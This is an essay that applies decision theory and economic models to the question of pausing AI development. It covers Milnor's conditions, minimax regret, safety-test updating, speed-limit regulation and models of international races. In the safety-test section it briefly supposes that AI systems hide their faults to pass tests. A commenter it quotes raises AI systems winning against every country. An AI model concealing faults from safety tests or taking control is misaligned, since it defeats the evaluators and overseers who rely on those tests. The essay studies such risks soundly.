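Every rule so far gives at least one answer that is hard to defend. Manski reports that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated act, and says the hard part is choosing among the others. One approach is to list conditions that any sensible rule should meet, then look for a rule that meets them all. The mathematician John Milnor tried this for decisions without probabilities in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND study republished in 1954, and found that the conditions conflict.

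### Milnor's conditions

Milnor compared maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and even odds, which means treating every state as equally likely. All four satisfy six of his ten conditions:

- Ordering: the rule ranks all the acts from best to worst, possibly with ties.
- Symmetry: the names and order of the acts and states make no difference.
- Strong domination: an act that is better than another in every state ranks above it.
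- Continuity: if one act ranks above another as the payoffs approach certain values, the ranking does not reverse when they reach those values.
- Linearity: multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every payoff, does not change the ranking.
- Dominated additions: adding an act that is no better than some existing act in any state does not change how the old acts rank.

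At least one rule breaks each of the other four.

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz's rule | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New acts: adding any act leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bonuses: adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duplicate states: listing a state twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
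| Lotteries: if two acts are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Minimax regret breaks the condition on new acts, as the sprint example showed, and maximin breaks the condition on bonuses. Suppose some unrelated good fortune would add 100 points in a hard world whatever the government did. Fast development would then be worth 100 in both worlds, and a pause would be worth 80 in an easy world and 160 in a hard one. Maximin would switch from a pause to fast development, although the gap between the two options in each world would be the same as before.

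Hurwicz's rule can score a lottery between two acts below either act when the chooser is optimistic. With three-quarters of the weight on the best outcome, an act worth 100 in an easy world and 0 in a hard one scores 75, and so does an act with those values swapped. A coin toss between them is worth 50 on average in both worlds, so it scores 50.

### Why no rule meets them all

The conflict appears if we add two acts, X and Y, to the running table.

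| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| X | 105 | 20 |
| Fast development | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 80 | 60 |
| Y | 75 | 50 |

X is better than fast development in both worlds, and a pause is better than Y in both. To compare X with Y, we can subtract 75 from every payoff in the easy world and 20 from every payoff in the hard one, which the bonus condition allows. X is now worth 30 and 0, and Y is worth 0 and 30. They differ only in which world gives the 30, so by symmetry they are equally good. A pause ranks above Y, Y ties with X, and X ranks above fast development, so a pause ranks above fast development. By the condition on new acts, this must still hold when X and Y are not available.

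The same reasoning works for other payoffs, and it always favours the act with the higher average. Now suppose someone lists the easy world four times. The average over the five states is then 80 for fast development and 76 for a pause, so the conditions that required a pause now require fast development. The duplicate-states condition still requires a pause, so no rule can satisfy all the conditions.

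Expected value avoids the conflict by giving up symmetry. Someone who puts the probability of a hard world at 10% doesn't regard the two worlds as interchangeable, and splitting the easy world into four splits its 90% probability among the parts. Anderson and Zachary see the failures of minimax regret as part of a more general result, first proved by Savage in 1954, that anyone who follows certain reasonable axioms must act as if maximising expected utility. This is a strong argument for using probabilities, but it doesn't establish which ones to use.

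### Which condition should go?

People who accept most of the same conditions still disagree about the best rule. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses a similar list of conditions by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz to reject both even odds and minimax regret. Under some further assumptions, the list implies that only the best and worst outcomes of each act matter, and the paper presents this as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. In the TU Delft lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010), the lecturer considers the condition on new acts particularly important, the one on bonuses less important and the one on duplicate states unimportant, and therefore favours even odds.

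For AI, the duplicate-states condition deserves more weight than that, since even odds put the probability of a hard world anywhere from 1/2 to 7/10, depending on the list of states. But a rule that looks only at best and worst outcomes has its own problem, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out. Consider three acts in three possible worlds:

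| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A and B each have the same payoff in World 2 as in World 3, so we can merge those worlds. A is then worth 0 in World 1 and 100 in the merged world, while B is worth 100 and 0, so by symmetry they are equally good. C has the same three payoffs as B in a different order, so it must be as good as B, and therefore as good as A. But A is better than C in World 2 and never worse, so A dominates C. Milnor's strong domination avoids a contradiction only because it requires one act to be better in every state. Jonathan, a reader of the post, concludes that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the outcomes in the middle.

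The derivation of maximin from axioms also depends on which payoffs are possible. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider cases where every possible payoff in a bad state is lower than every possible payoff in a good one. The payoffs in the running table fit this pattern, with 0 and 60 in a hard world and 80 and 100 in an easy one. If no other payoffs were possible, a rule that ignored the hard world would satisfy all the conditions Milnor used to derive maximin, and it would recommend fast development. Symmetry would no longer require the rule to treat the two worlds alike, because no payoff could occur in both.

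Puppe and Schlag show that maximin is again the only rule that satisfies the axioms if the payoff ranges in different states overlap and the rule meets one further condition. For AI, the ranges probably do overlap, because catastrophe is possible even if alignment is easy. But the axioms alone do not show that a cautious government must focus on the worst state.

### When a safety test arrives

So far the government has chosen once, with fixed information. Now suppose it can run a safety test before choosing. AI systems pass the test 90% of the time in easy worlds and 10% of the time in hard ones, and for simplicity the test takes no time.

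Someone who starts with a 25% probability of a hard world, the break-even point, should update it as follows:

probability of a hard world after a pass = (0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 3.6%.

After a failure it is 75%. Fast development therefore has the higher expected value after a pass, and a pause has the higher expected value after a failure. Acting on the test result has an expected value of 87, compared with 75 for either act without the test.

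The table shows what each plan is worth in each world, averaged over the possible test results.

| Plan | Easy world | Hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop fast | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Always pause | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Follow the test | 98 | 54 | 6 |

A government that uses minimax regret to choose a plan in advance will follow the test, because the largest regret is then only 6. But if the system passes and the government applies the rule again, it faces the original table and pauses, contrary to its plan. It would also pause after a failure, so the test makes no difference.

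A rule is dynamically consistent if people who use it to make a plan still want to follow the plan at each later stage. Expected value has this property as long as people update their probabilities correctly. Minimax regret lacks it here because it multiplies each regret by the probability of a pass before the test, but not after a pass. In advance, the regret from developing fast after a pass is 60 × 0.1 = 6, because only 10% of systems pass in a hard world. The regret from pausing after a pass is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Once a system has passed, the rule no longer uses these probabilities and compares 60 with 20.

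Puppe and Schlag interpret one of the axioms behind minimax regret as a form of time consistency, meaning that it should not matter whether people choose before or after they learn that they will face a decision. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom when the chance of facing the decision is the same in every state. A decision that arises only after a system passes a useful safety test doesn't meet this condition, because a pass is informative only if it is more likely in one state than in the other.

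Maximin is consistent in this example, but only because it never uses the test. In advance, following the test guarantees 54 and always pausing guarantees 60, so maximin recommends always pausing. After a pass, pausing still guarantees 60 and the alternative guarantees 0, so maximin still recommends pausing. *Econometrics For Decision Making* makes a similar observation in a medical setting, where maximin "ignores the trial data, whatever they may be".

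Before a test is run, maximin can favor a plan to follow its result if each act does worst in a different state. If a pause were worth 0 in an easy world instead of 80, either act alone would guarantee only 0, while following the test would guarantee 54. After a pass, however, both acts would again have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin would not favor fast development.

Better tests don't solve this problem unless they are perfect, because once the evidence is in, rules without probabilities can use it only if it eliminates a state. Even if only one system in a million passed in a hard world, a government that applied either rule after a pass would still pause, because a hard world would still be possible. A plausibility threshold that excludes states with a probability below 1% would help, since two independent passes lower the probability of a hard world from 25% to about 0.4%, but this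 calculation requires a starting probability.

A range of probabilities is a less demanding starting point. The advisers' range of 5% to 60% becomes about 0.6% to 14% after a pass and 32% to 93% after a failure. The first new range is entirely below the 25% break-even point and the second is entirely above it, so the advisers no longer need to settle their disagreement. Maxmin expected utility would also recommend following the test, both beforehand and afterwards, whenever the original range's upper bound is below 75%. But no imperfect test can change a range of 0 to 100%, which represents complete ignorance.

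### Committing to the plan

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the government should choose a plan in advance and stick to it. For example, it could pass a law allowing fast development if a system passes the test. This would limit the largest regret to 6. Governments often bind themselves this way, and tripwires would be another example.

The reply works if the government knows about the test beforehand and can commit to a plan. It is less convincing for unexpected evidence, such as a new way to inspect a model's internal workings, because no earlier plan will cover it. It also implies that two governments with the same evidence and payoffs should act differently after a pass if only one of them made a plan before the test, even though the plan changes neither how likely alignment is to be hard nor what is at stake.

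The government must also know how reliable the test is. If systems in a hard world might pass up to 90% of the time, perhaps because they hide their faults, following the test could have a regret of 54 in that world. Always pausing would then be the better plan under minimax regret. With these payoffs, minimax regret favors following the test only if the highest plausible pass rate in a hard world is below one third.

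### A company that learns in private

The company developing a system often learns more about it than the government does. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study this situation in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). In their model, a company decides how far to develop a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and development is irreversible. The company and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, but only the company learns more as development proceeds. Given the same beliefs, the company would always want to go at least as far as the regulator would, for instance because other people bear some of the harm.

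The regulator can tax or limit development, but doesn't know whether the company will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly. The regulator looks for the policy whose worst case is best, as in maximin. Economists describe this as a game in which "nature" chooses the learning process that is worst for the regulator. The worst case applies only to the learning process, because the regulator already has a probability that the technology is harmful.

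Under a weak policy, such as no regulation or a tax proportional to development, the worst case is usually a process that occasionally produces bad news. As long as no disaster happens, the company becomes just optimistic enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because each year without a disaster makes them look safer.

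A version of one of their examples, with illustrative numbers, shows how bad the result can be. The company gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. The public has the same gains and losses, but in the harmful case it also loses 0.01 times the square of the number of units. If the company is 51% sure that the technology is beneficial, it will develop as much as it can. At 100 units, the company's expected gain is 2 and the public's expected loss is 47, and the public's expected loss keeps growing without limit as development increases. The public would do best if the company stopped after about two units.

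A fixed fee combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. Below the quota, the company pays no extra tax for further development, so it stops early if it learns enough bad news. The company is less cautious than the regulator, so the regulator would also want to stop in those cases. At the quota, the company must stop however optimistic it is.

The worst case under this policy is that the company learns nothing and develops all the way to the quota. Any private learning could only lead the company to stop earlier, for reasons the regulator would share. No other policy can guarantee a better outcome, because the company might learn nothing under that policy too, and the fee and quota are already the best policy for that case.

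Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this policy to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products within set limits. More than 50 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes for financial technology by 2020. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change. Under a hard quota, the company must stop even when it has excellent evidence that going further would benefit everyone. The regulator cannot safely make an exception, because a company with weak evidence would also want to continue.

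### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. People may discover a technology's dangers simply because time passes, as well as by scaling it up. The regulator now caps the level of development in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives. The right caps for the company follow the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information.

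In a two-period example, deploying a system gains the public 1 point per period if it is safe and loses 3 if it is harmful, and nobody can withdraw it later. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20%. Between the periods, everyone sees the result of the earlier safety test, which safe systems pass 90% of the time and harmful ones 10%.

Immediate deployment has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per period, or 0.4 in total. Waiting and deploying only after a pass has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.66 points. The regulator should therefore block deployment in the first period, even though its expected value is positive, and allow it in the second if the system passes.

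Suppose the company gains 1 from a safe system but loses only 1 from a harmful one. Without a cap, it would deploy immediately, because it expects 1.2 points from deploying and 0.7 from waiting. With the cap, it can deploy only after a pass. If it has no private information, it will deploy then, and the public's expected payoff will be 0.66.

If the company knows more than the regulator, the public can only do better. The only change is that the company sometimes holds back after a pass, which it does only if it thinks the chance of harm is above 50%. The public would want it to hold back at anything above 25%, so the public benefits whenever the company does. The company may still deploy at 40%, which is bad for the public, but the regulator's original calculation already included such cases because it averaged over everything the company might know.

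The general proof must also cover companies that go slowly to keep the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that going slowly for this reason also benefits the regulator. Their guarantee holds for every way the company might learn more than the regulator, and every company that is, in their model's sense, more willing to take risks than the public.

Other policies can give the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that is also time-consistent. Their definition of time consistency differs from the one used for the safety test. A policy is time-consistent if, after any history, the regulator cannot find a new policy for the remaining periods that would do at least as well whatever the company knows and wants, and better in some cases. This must hold even after histories that would never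 occur under the policy.

The other policies must have the same caps, and may not penalise a company overall for developing up to them. They can differ only in the payments below the caps. For instance, a regulator might promise payments that increase as the company approaches the cap. It would later do better to even them out, because the company would then be more willing to stop early after bad news. A company that foresaw this would not believe the original promise. The speed limit has no such payments, so the regulator has nothing to gain by changing it.

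Under this worst-case policy, the regulator responds to a safety test because it starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and updates it. It assumes the worst case only about the company's private knowledge and motives. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Their approach would not help a government that had no starting probability, or whose advisers could not agree on one.

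The basic model also assumes that delay provides information but does not make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, for example through safety research, and is less likely to do so at higher levels of development. The regulator then has two reasons to wait, to learn more and to let the technology become safer, and the caps should reflect both.

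They do not say how strict the limits on AI should be now, who should set them, or how to enforce them. In a version dated June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In the worst case of their 2024 paper, the same kind of evidence, an absence of disasters, keeps the company developing. Their models contain only one company, so no rival can go faster while it waits.

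## Pausing or racing when a rival may break the pause

A pause is worth 60 in a hard world only if it holds. A rival that keeps developing AI during the pause could take the lead, cause the catastrophe itself, or both. The table below, again with illustrative payoffs, adds uncertainty about whether the rival would break a pause if the chooser began one.

| | Easy, rival keeps the pause | Hard, rival keeps the pause | Easy, rival breaks it | Hard, rival breaks it |
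|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

If alignment is easy and the rival breaks the pause, the rival's AI works as intended, but the country that paused falls behind the rival. This outcome scores 20 in the table. If alignment is hard, the rival causes the catastrophe that the pause was meant to prevent, so pausing scores 0.

Maximin no longer recommends a pause, because the worst outcome of each act is 0. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which are 0 for fast development and 20 for a pause, so it recommends a pause. But if leximin counted equal payoffs only once, it would compare 100 for fast development with 20 for a pause and recommend fast development.

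Fast development is now the minimax regret choice. Its largest regret is 60, when alignment is hard and the rival would have kept the pause. The largest regret from pausing is 80, when alignment is easy and the rival breaks the pause.

This result depends on the score given to living under the rival's lead. If that score were above 40, the largest regret from pausing would be below 60, and minimax regret would recommend a pause. Some people might instead consider a rival's permanent dominance worse than extinction and score it at −20. The worst outcome of pausing would then be worse than that of racing, so maximin would recommend racing.

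The table also favors fast development by assuming that a country that races will stay ahead. If racing against such a rival succeeded only half the time, fast development would be worth 60 in the third column instead of 100. The largest regret from pausing would then be 40, and minimax regret would again favor a pause.

### How the break-even probability rises

Write *q* for the chance that the rival would break a pause. A pause is then worth 80 − 60*q* on average in an easy world and 60 − 60*q* in a hard one. It loses 20 + 60*q* compared with fast development if alignment is easy and gains 60 − 60*q* if it is hard. The break-even probability of a hard world is therefore

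(20 + 60*q*) / 80, or 25% + 75% × *q*.

If *q*, the probability that the rival breaks the pause, is 50%, the break-even probability of a hard world rises from 25% to 62.5%. Someone who puts the probability of a hard world at 50% should pause only if *q* is below one third. Someone who puts it at 30% should pause only if *q* is below about 7%.

The formula assumes that the rival is equally likely to break the pause in both worlds. But evidence that alignment is hard might frighten the rival too. A pause is more attractive if the rival is more likely to respect it in the hard world, where it matters. If the rival has an 80% chance of breaking the pause in an easy world and a 20% chance in a hard one, the break-even probability is 59%. If those figures are reversed, it is 73%.

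### The claim that minimax regret rules out a pause

In February 2026 a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, used minimax regret to argue that no rational government could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was.

In a game that continues indefinitely, each side can gain more from future cooperation than from cheating once. The author thinks the race to superintelligence is different, because a country that got far enough ahead could make the others give up, which would end the game. Cheating would also be hard to detect. Everyone would know about a nuclear attack within minutes, but a secret AI project could look like ordinary development or safety research until it succeeded.

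The regret argument assumes that a government cannot estimate how likely its rival is to cheat or how likely cheating is to succeed. If the government pauses and the rival wins, it misses an astronomically valuable prize and can never recover its position. If the government cheats, the worst result the author considers is getting caught and suffering sanctions or military strikes, which is a limited loss. Pausing therefore has the larger maximum regret. The author concludes that a government should pause only if it is confident that its rival's chance of cheating is very close to zero.

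The prize is finite in this argument. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, by the same author, used an infinite prize, which the author now considers a mistake.

The most important assumption is that a country would benefit from being the only one with superintelligence. In the four-state table, making this assumption is equivalent to deleting both columns where alignment is hard. Fast development scores higher in both remaining columns, 100 to 80 and 100 to 20. If there is no penalty for getting caught, it therefore dominates, and minimax regret isn't needed to choose it.

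With the hard world included, pausing can be the better choice under minimax regret even if a government is not nearly certain that its rival will comply. Suppose the government knows only that *q* is between zero and some upper bound. The largest regret from fast development is still 60, and the largest regret from pausing is 20 plus 60 times the upper bound. Pausing is therefore the better choice if the upper bound is below two thirds.

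This result would reverse if winning alone were worth much more and the other payoffs stayed the same. For example, if fast development were worth 1,000 in an easy world, pausing would have a regret of up to 980. But someone who expects that much from superintelligence should probably also place a high value on reaching it safely after a pause.

One commenter on the post objected that AI systems might win, leaving no country in control. The commenter added that this risk could fall as researchers learn more, so a pause would improve the chance that any humans win. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat on a pause, because it would also lose if AI systems won.

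The author conceded that the model assumes a positive prize, which becomes a lottery if the winner might suffer a catastrophe. But the author thought alignment risk makes an agreement harder to keep, for three reasons. Inspectors could not tell whether a rival was using its computers to make AI safer or to cheat. Evidence from a pause might fit both a safe system and an unsafe one. And the countries or groups most willing to cheat would probably be the most reckless.

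They also disagreed about inspection. The commenter suggested preventing anyone from building very advanced chip factories or giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The author replied that better software might allow a breakthrough without them.

After the author's concession, the argument no longer shows that pausing is irrational at every level of danger. The remaining points are reasons to expect that *q* is high or that a pause would achieve little. If they are right, racing may still be the better choice, but governments would have to estimate both *q* and how much a pause would achieve to know.

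### When the danger is enough to stop two states racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model that includes the danger to the winner. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure based on expert surveys, and zero if a pausing state wins.

A pause in this model means slower development with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win. If two states are equally capable and fairly sure what building superintelligence requires, and only one pauses, it has an 18% chance of beating the one that races.

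A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured in the same units, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
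| Winner takes all, moderate technological uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, low technological uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

These thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. The first three can occur between equals, with the figures here taken from the top row:

- Preemption: *C* is below 1.6, and both states race whatever the other does.
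- Trust: *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. Each state wants to pause if the other will, but to race if the other races, so the result depends on what they expect of each other.
- Safe harmony: *C* is above 8.9, and both states pause whatever the other does.
- Subversion: one state has a large lead and pauses, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

Subversion occurs because a large lead makes it easier for the leader to pause and harder for its rival to do so. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes everything, and the leader would have a 95% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard should race unless *C* is above 3.9. When the states are evenly matched, that threshold is 1.6.

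*C* depends on how bad a government thinks it would be to lose the race safely, as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be, so it can be as low as 1.6 even for a catastrophe that could include extinction. If a government considered subordination to a rival as bad as extinction, *C* would be 0 and both states would race. The same judgement changed the recommendations in the four-state table.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that a pausing winner has no chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance were 10% and the speeds stayed the same, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 6.

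Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the new national safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't establish how large *C* is when a government compares catastrophe with losing to a rival. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

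### When the danger makes no difference

In another model, by contrast, a worse catastrophe does nothing to discourage a race. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers two states that can each deploy advanced AI first. Write π for the chance that the AI is safe, *V* for the value of winning, *D* for the loss in a catastrophe and *I* for the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

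leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

Both states suffer the catastrophe, so the same term appears in the payoffs for leading and following and cancels when a state compares them. A state therefore prefers to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

With illustrative values of 100 for *V*, 1,000 for *D*, 10 for *I* and 80% for π, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200. If *D* were ten times larger, the leader would expect to lose 1,930 and the follower 2,000. Leading is better than following by 70 in both cases, although both states would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of values that produces this result the "suicide region". He contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

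The cancellation depends on what happens if a state holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so holding back prevents nothing. This corresponds to the last column of the four-state table, where both acts are worth 0. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses might still win, and its win would be safe, so its choice affects the risk. Which model fits a government's situation depends on how much holding back would reduce the chance of disaster.

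Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state considers itself the safer developer. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Leading would then lower the chance of a loss of 1,000 by 10 percentage points, which adds 100 to the advantage of 70. Tan calls this extra 100 the saviour premium. The premium grows with *D*, so the governments that fear catastrophe most may have the strongest reason to race. It would be negative for a state that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own.

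Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race by serving as a warning. Such a disaster might convince governments that *D* is larger, but *D* does not affect their choice. The disaster could also lower their estimate of π, which does affect it, but in the example π would have to fall to 10% before a state stopped preferring to lead.

One solution is for the winner to share the value of safe AI with the follower. If the follower received half, neither state would gain by going first. In the example, about 44% would be enough. Tan suggests treaties to do this, although the winner would have to honour such a treaty once it had the power to ignore it.

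Tan also proposes making whoever deploys first liable for the damage, for example through money held in escrow. His formula for the necessary liability appears to be wrong, because it gives zero when the winner takes everything. His other equations imply that the liability would have to equal *D*, the entire shared loss. The threat of owing that much is unlikely to deter a government, since nobody could collect it after an extinction.

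### One-sided and mutual pauses

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan compares a pause by one country with a pause by two, using his scenario of rapid AI progress. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and most of its early progress comes from the spread of the leader's ideas. If both countries race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the freed computing power for safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it is 27%.

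The second country's participation makes little difference in the first year, because the leader causes most of the danger in this scenario and the follower slows down as it runs out of ideas to copy. But after 12 months, the follower overtakes a leader that has paused alone. A joint pause can continue beyond that, and at 24 months it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

These figures assume that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by stopping it. The results are much worse if both countries finish.

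| | First country to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The gap between the columns shows that a pause may achieve little if a less careful country later builds the same systems anyway.

Gan also examines whether two countries would keep an agreement. He chooses the following payoffs for each country, before it pays for monitoring:

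| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring can deter cheating if a country that discovers it still has time to restart its own programme. A country caught cheating in time gets 1.0, the payoff from a race, and one that escapes detection gets 3.2. With a 32% chance of detection in time, cheating is worth an average of 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement, so a higher chance deters it. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* assumes that successful cheating ends the game, whereas here the other country has months to react.

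The time a cheating follower needs to catch the paused leader shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding computers. It is 12 months at the start but would be less than six after two years of compliance, so the countries would have to monitor each other more intensively to have the same chance of detecting cheating. In the example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

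If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. The research makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more reason to continue it.

An agreement is harder to sustain when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower six months behind with as many computers as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost the same as in that example, the two countries could never sustain an agreement.

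A very dangerous race can also weaken deterrence. Gan's payoffs assume that a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe. At the scenario's 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work, but by month 10.4 monitoring would again be too expensive.

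These dates depend on payoffs that Gan says no evidence supports. He also assumes that inspectors never report cheating that didn't happen, and that joint racing remains possible even when an agreement could work. Monitoring may therefore make a pause stable without guaranteeing that governments will agree to one.

### Would a pause backfire?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) disputes the payoffs, arguing that the pause governments would actually adopt would be very different from the one supporters imagine and would increase the risk of catastrophe.

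One reason is that a pause could hurt alignment research. Belrose thinks this research improves when people test ideas on real systems and correct what goes wrong. A pause would limit them to existing models, and she fears they would return to the speculative work of the years before large language models. This would lower the four-state table's payoff of 60 for a pause that holds in a hard world. If that payoff fell to 20, the break-even probability would be 50% even if the rival never broke the pause.

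A pause when Belrose wrote would have limited researchers to models like GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well. A pause in 2026 would leave researchers with much more capable models to study, so this objection is weaker now. It still applies to dangers that appear only in systems nobody has built.

Belrose also argues that chips would keep improving during a pause. She notes that the computing power available for a given price doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, developers could run models 16 times faster after a ten-year pause, and progress might jump when the pause ended. A two-year pause would give an improvement of only about 1.7 times, although companies would also buy more chips. Computing power grows much faster than this in Gan's scenario, but a pause still reduces risk there because he assumes safety research continues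 to be productive. He and Belrose therefore disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn without stronger models.

Belrose also expects a realistic pause to cover only some countries. Researchers who care least about safety would move to countries outside the pause or work for them remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Belrose is partly claiming that *q* is high. The argument also implies that 20 is too generous for a broken pause in an easy world, because a reckless developer might cause a catastrophe even in that world.

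She does not support a worldwide pause either. She thinks the global institutions needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. If a pause that held had a 10% chance of this outcome, scored as 0, the break-even probability would rise from 25% to 34%. With a 30% chance, it would be 51%. On this view, stricter enforcement alone cannot make a pause attractive, since it may lower *q* but raise the risk of tyranny.

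Belrose gives reasons to expect these effects but does not measure them. Her reasons are most persuasive against a long national ban that ends suddenly, and less so against a short pause that governments lift in stages. But she argues that political pressure would make an orderly end unlikely.

### Who chooses, and what they mean by a pause

A company, a government and a group of governments can agree about how hard alignment is and still have reason to choose differently. The table shows the size of this effect for illustrative values of *q*. If *q* is treated as known, a pause is the minimax-regret choice when *q* is below one third.

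| Who decides | Chance that a rival continues | Break-even probability of a hard world | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 100% | 100% | Fast |
| One government | 50% | 62.5% | Fast |
| Governments with a monitored agreement | 10% | 32.5% | Pause |
| Governments with an agreement that always holds | 0% | 25% | Pause |

A company that pauses alone should expect its competitors to continue, since they have promised nothing. If it aims to delay advanced AI for everyone, fast development is at least as good as pausing, whether alignment is easy or hard. But a company may also pause for a few weeks to repair a fault in its own system, as some did in 2026. Suppose such a pause loses half a point through delay and, if alignment is hard, lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would lose 100 points by 2 percentage points. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability that alignment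 is hard is above 25%, even if no competitor stops.

A government can stop every company in its country, but the effect on risk depends on the country's position in the race. In Gan's scenario, the leader can lower the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% by pausing alone for a year. If the follower gave up, the chance would fall only to 75%, because the leader's development carries that much risk on its own. The 50% row is therefore too pessimistic for a leader planning a short pause. If such a pause has any value in a hard world when the rival continues, its worst outcome is better than 0, and maximin recommends it without a tie-break.

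Governments that choose together can compare a joint pause directly with a joint race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race each expect 0.5 from a joint pause and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from a joint race, so they should pause together even if *C* is zero. If they chose separately, both would race unless *C* was above 1.6.

The word "pause" also covers very different policies. In Gan's scenario, the 29% chance applies if the leader puts the freed computing power into safety research. If the leader stops that research too and uses all its computing power to serve customers, the chance is 71%, and the follower overtakes it.

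## Whether tiny probabilities of catastrophe take over the decision

The worked example sets *V*, the value at stake, at 100. That figure could be far too low if a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from being born. But a large enough *V* seems to make caution the right choice however unlikely a hard world is, and many people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

The break-even formula shows how it happens. A pause has the higher expected value when

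*p* > (*c* + *kV*) / (*drV*).

This example keeps the chance of catastrophe at full speed in a hard world, *d*, at 0.8, the share of risk that a pause removes, *r*, at 0.25, and the loss from delay, *c*, at 3. It also assumes for now that the pause creates no danger of its own, so *k* is 0. The threshold is then 15% if the stake, *V*, is 100 and 0.0015% if *V* is 1,000,000. Someone who accepted the larger stake would have to support a pause even if the chance that alignment is hard were only 1 in 50,000.

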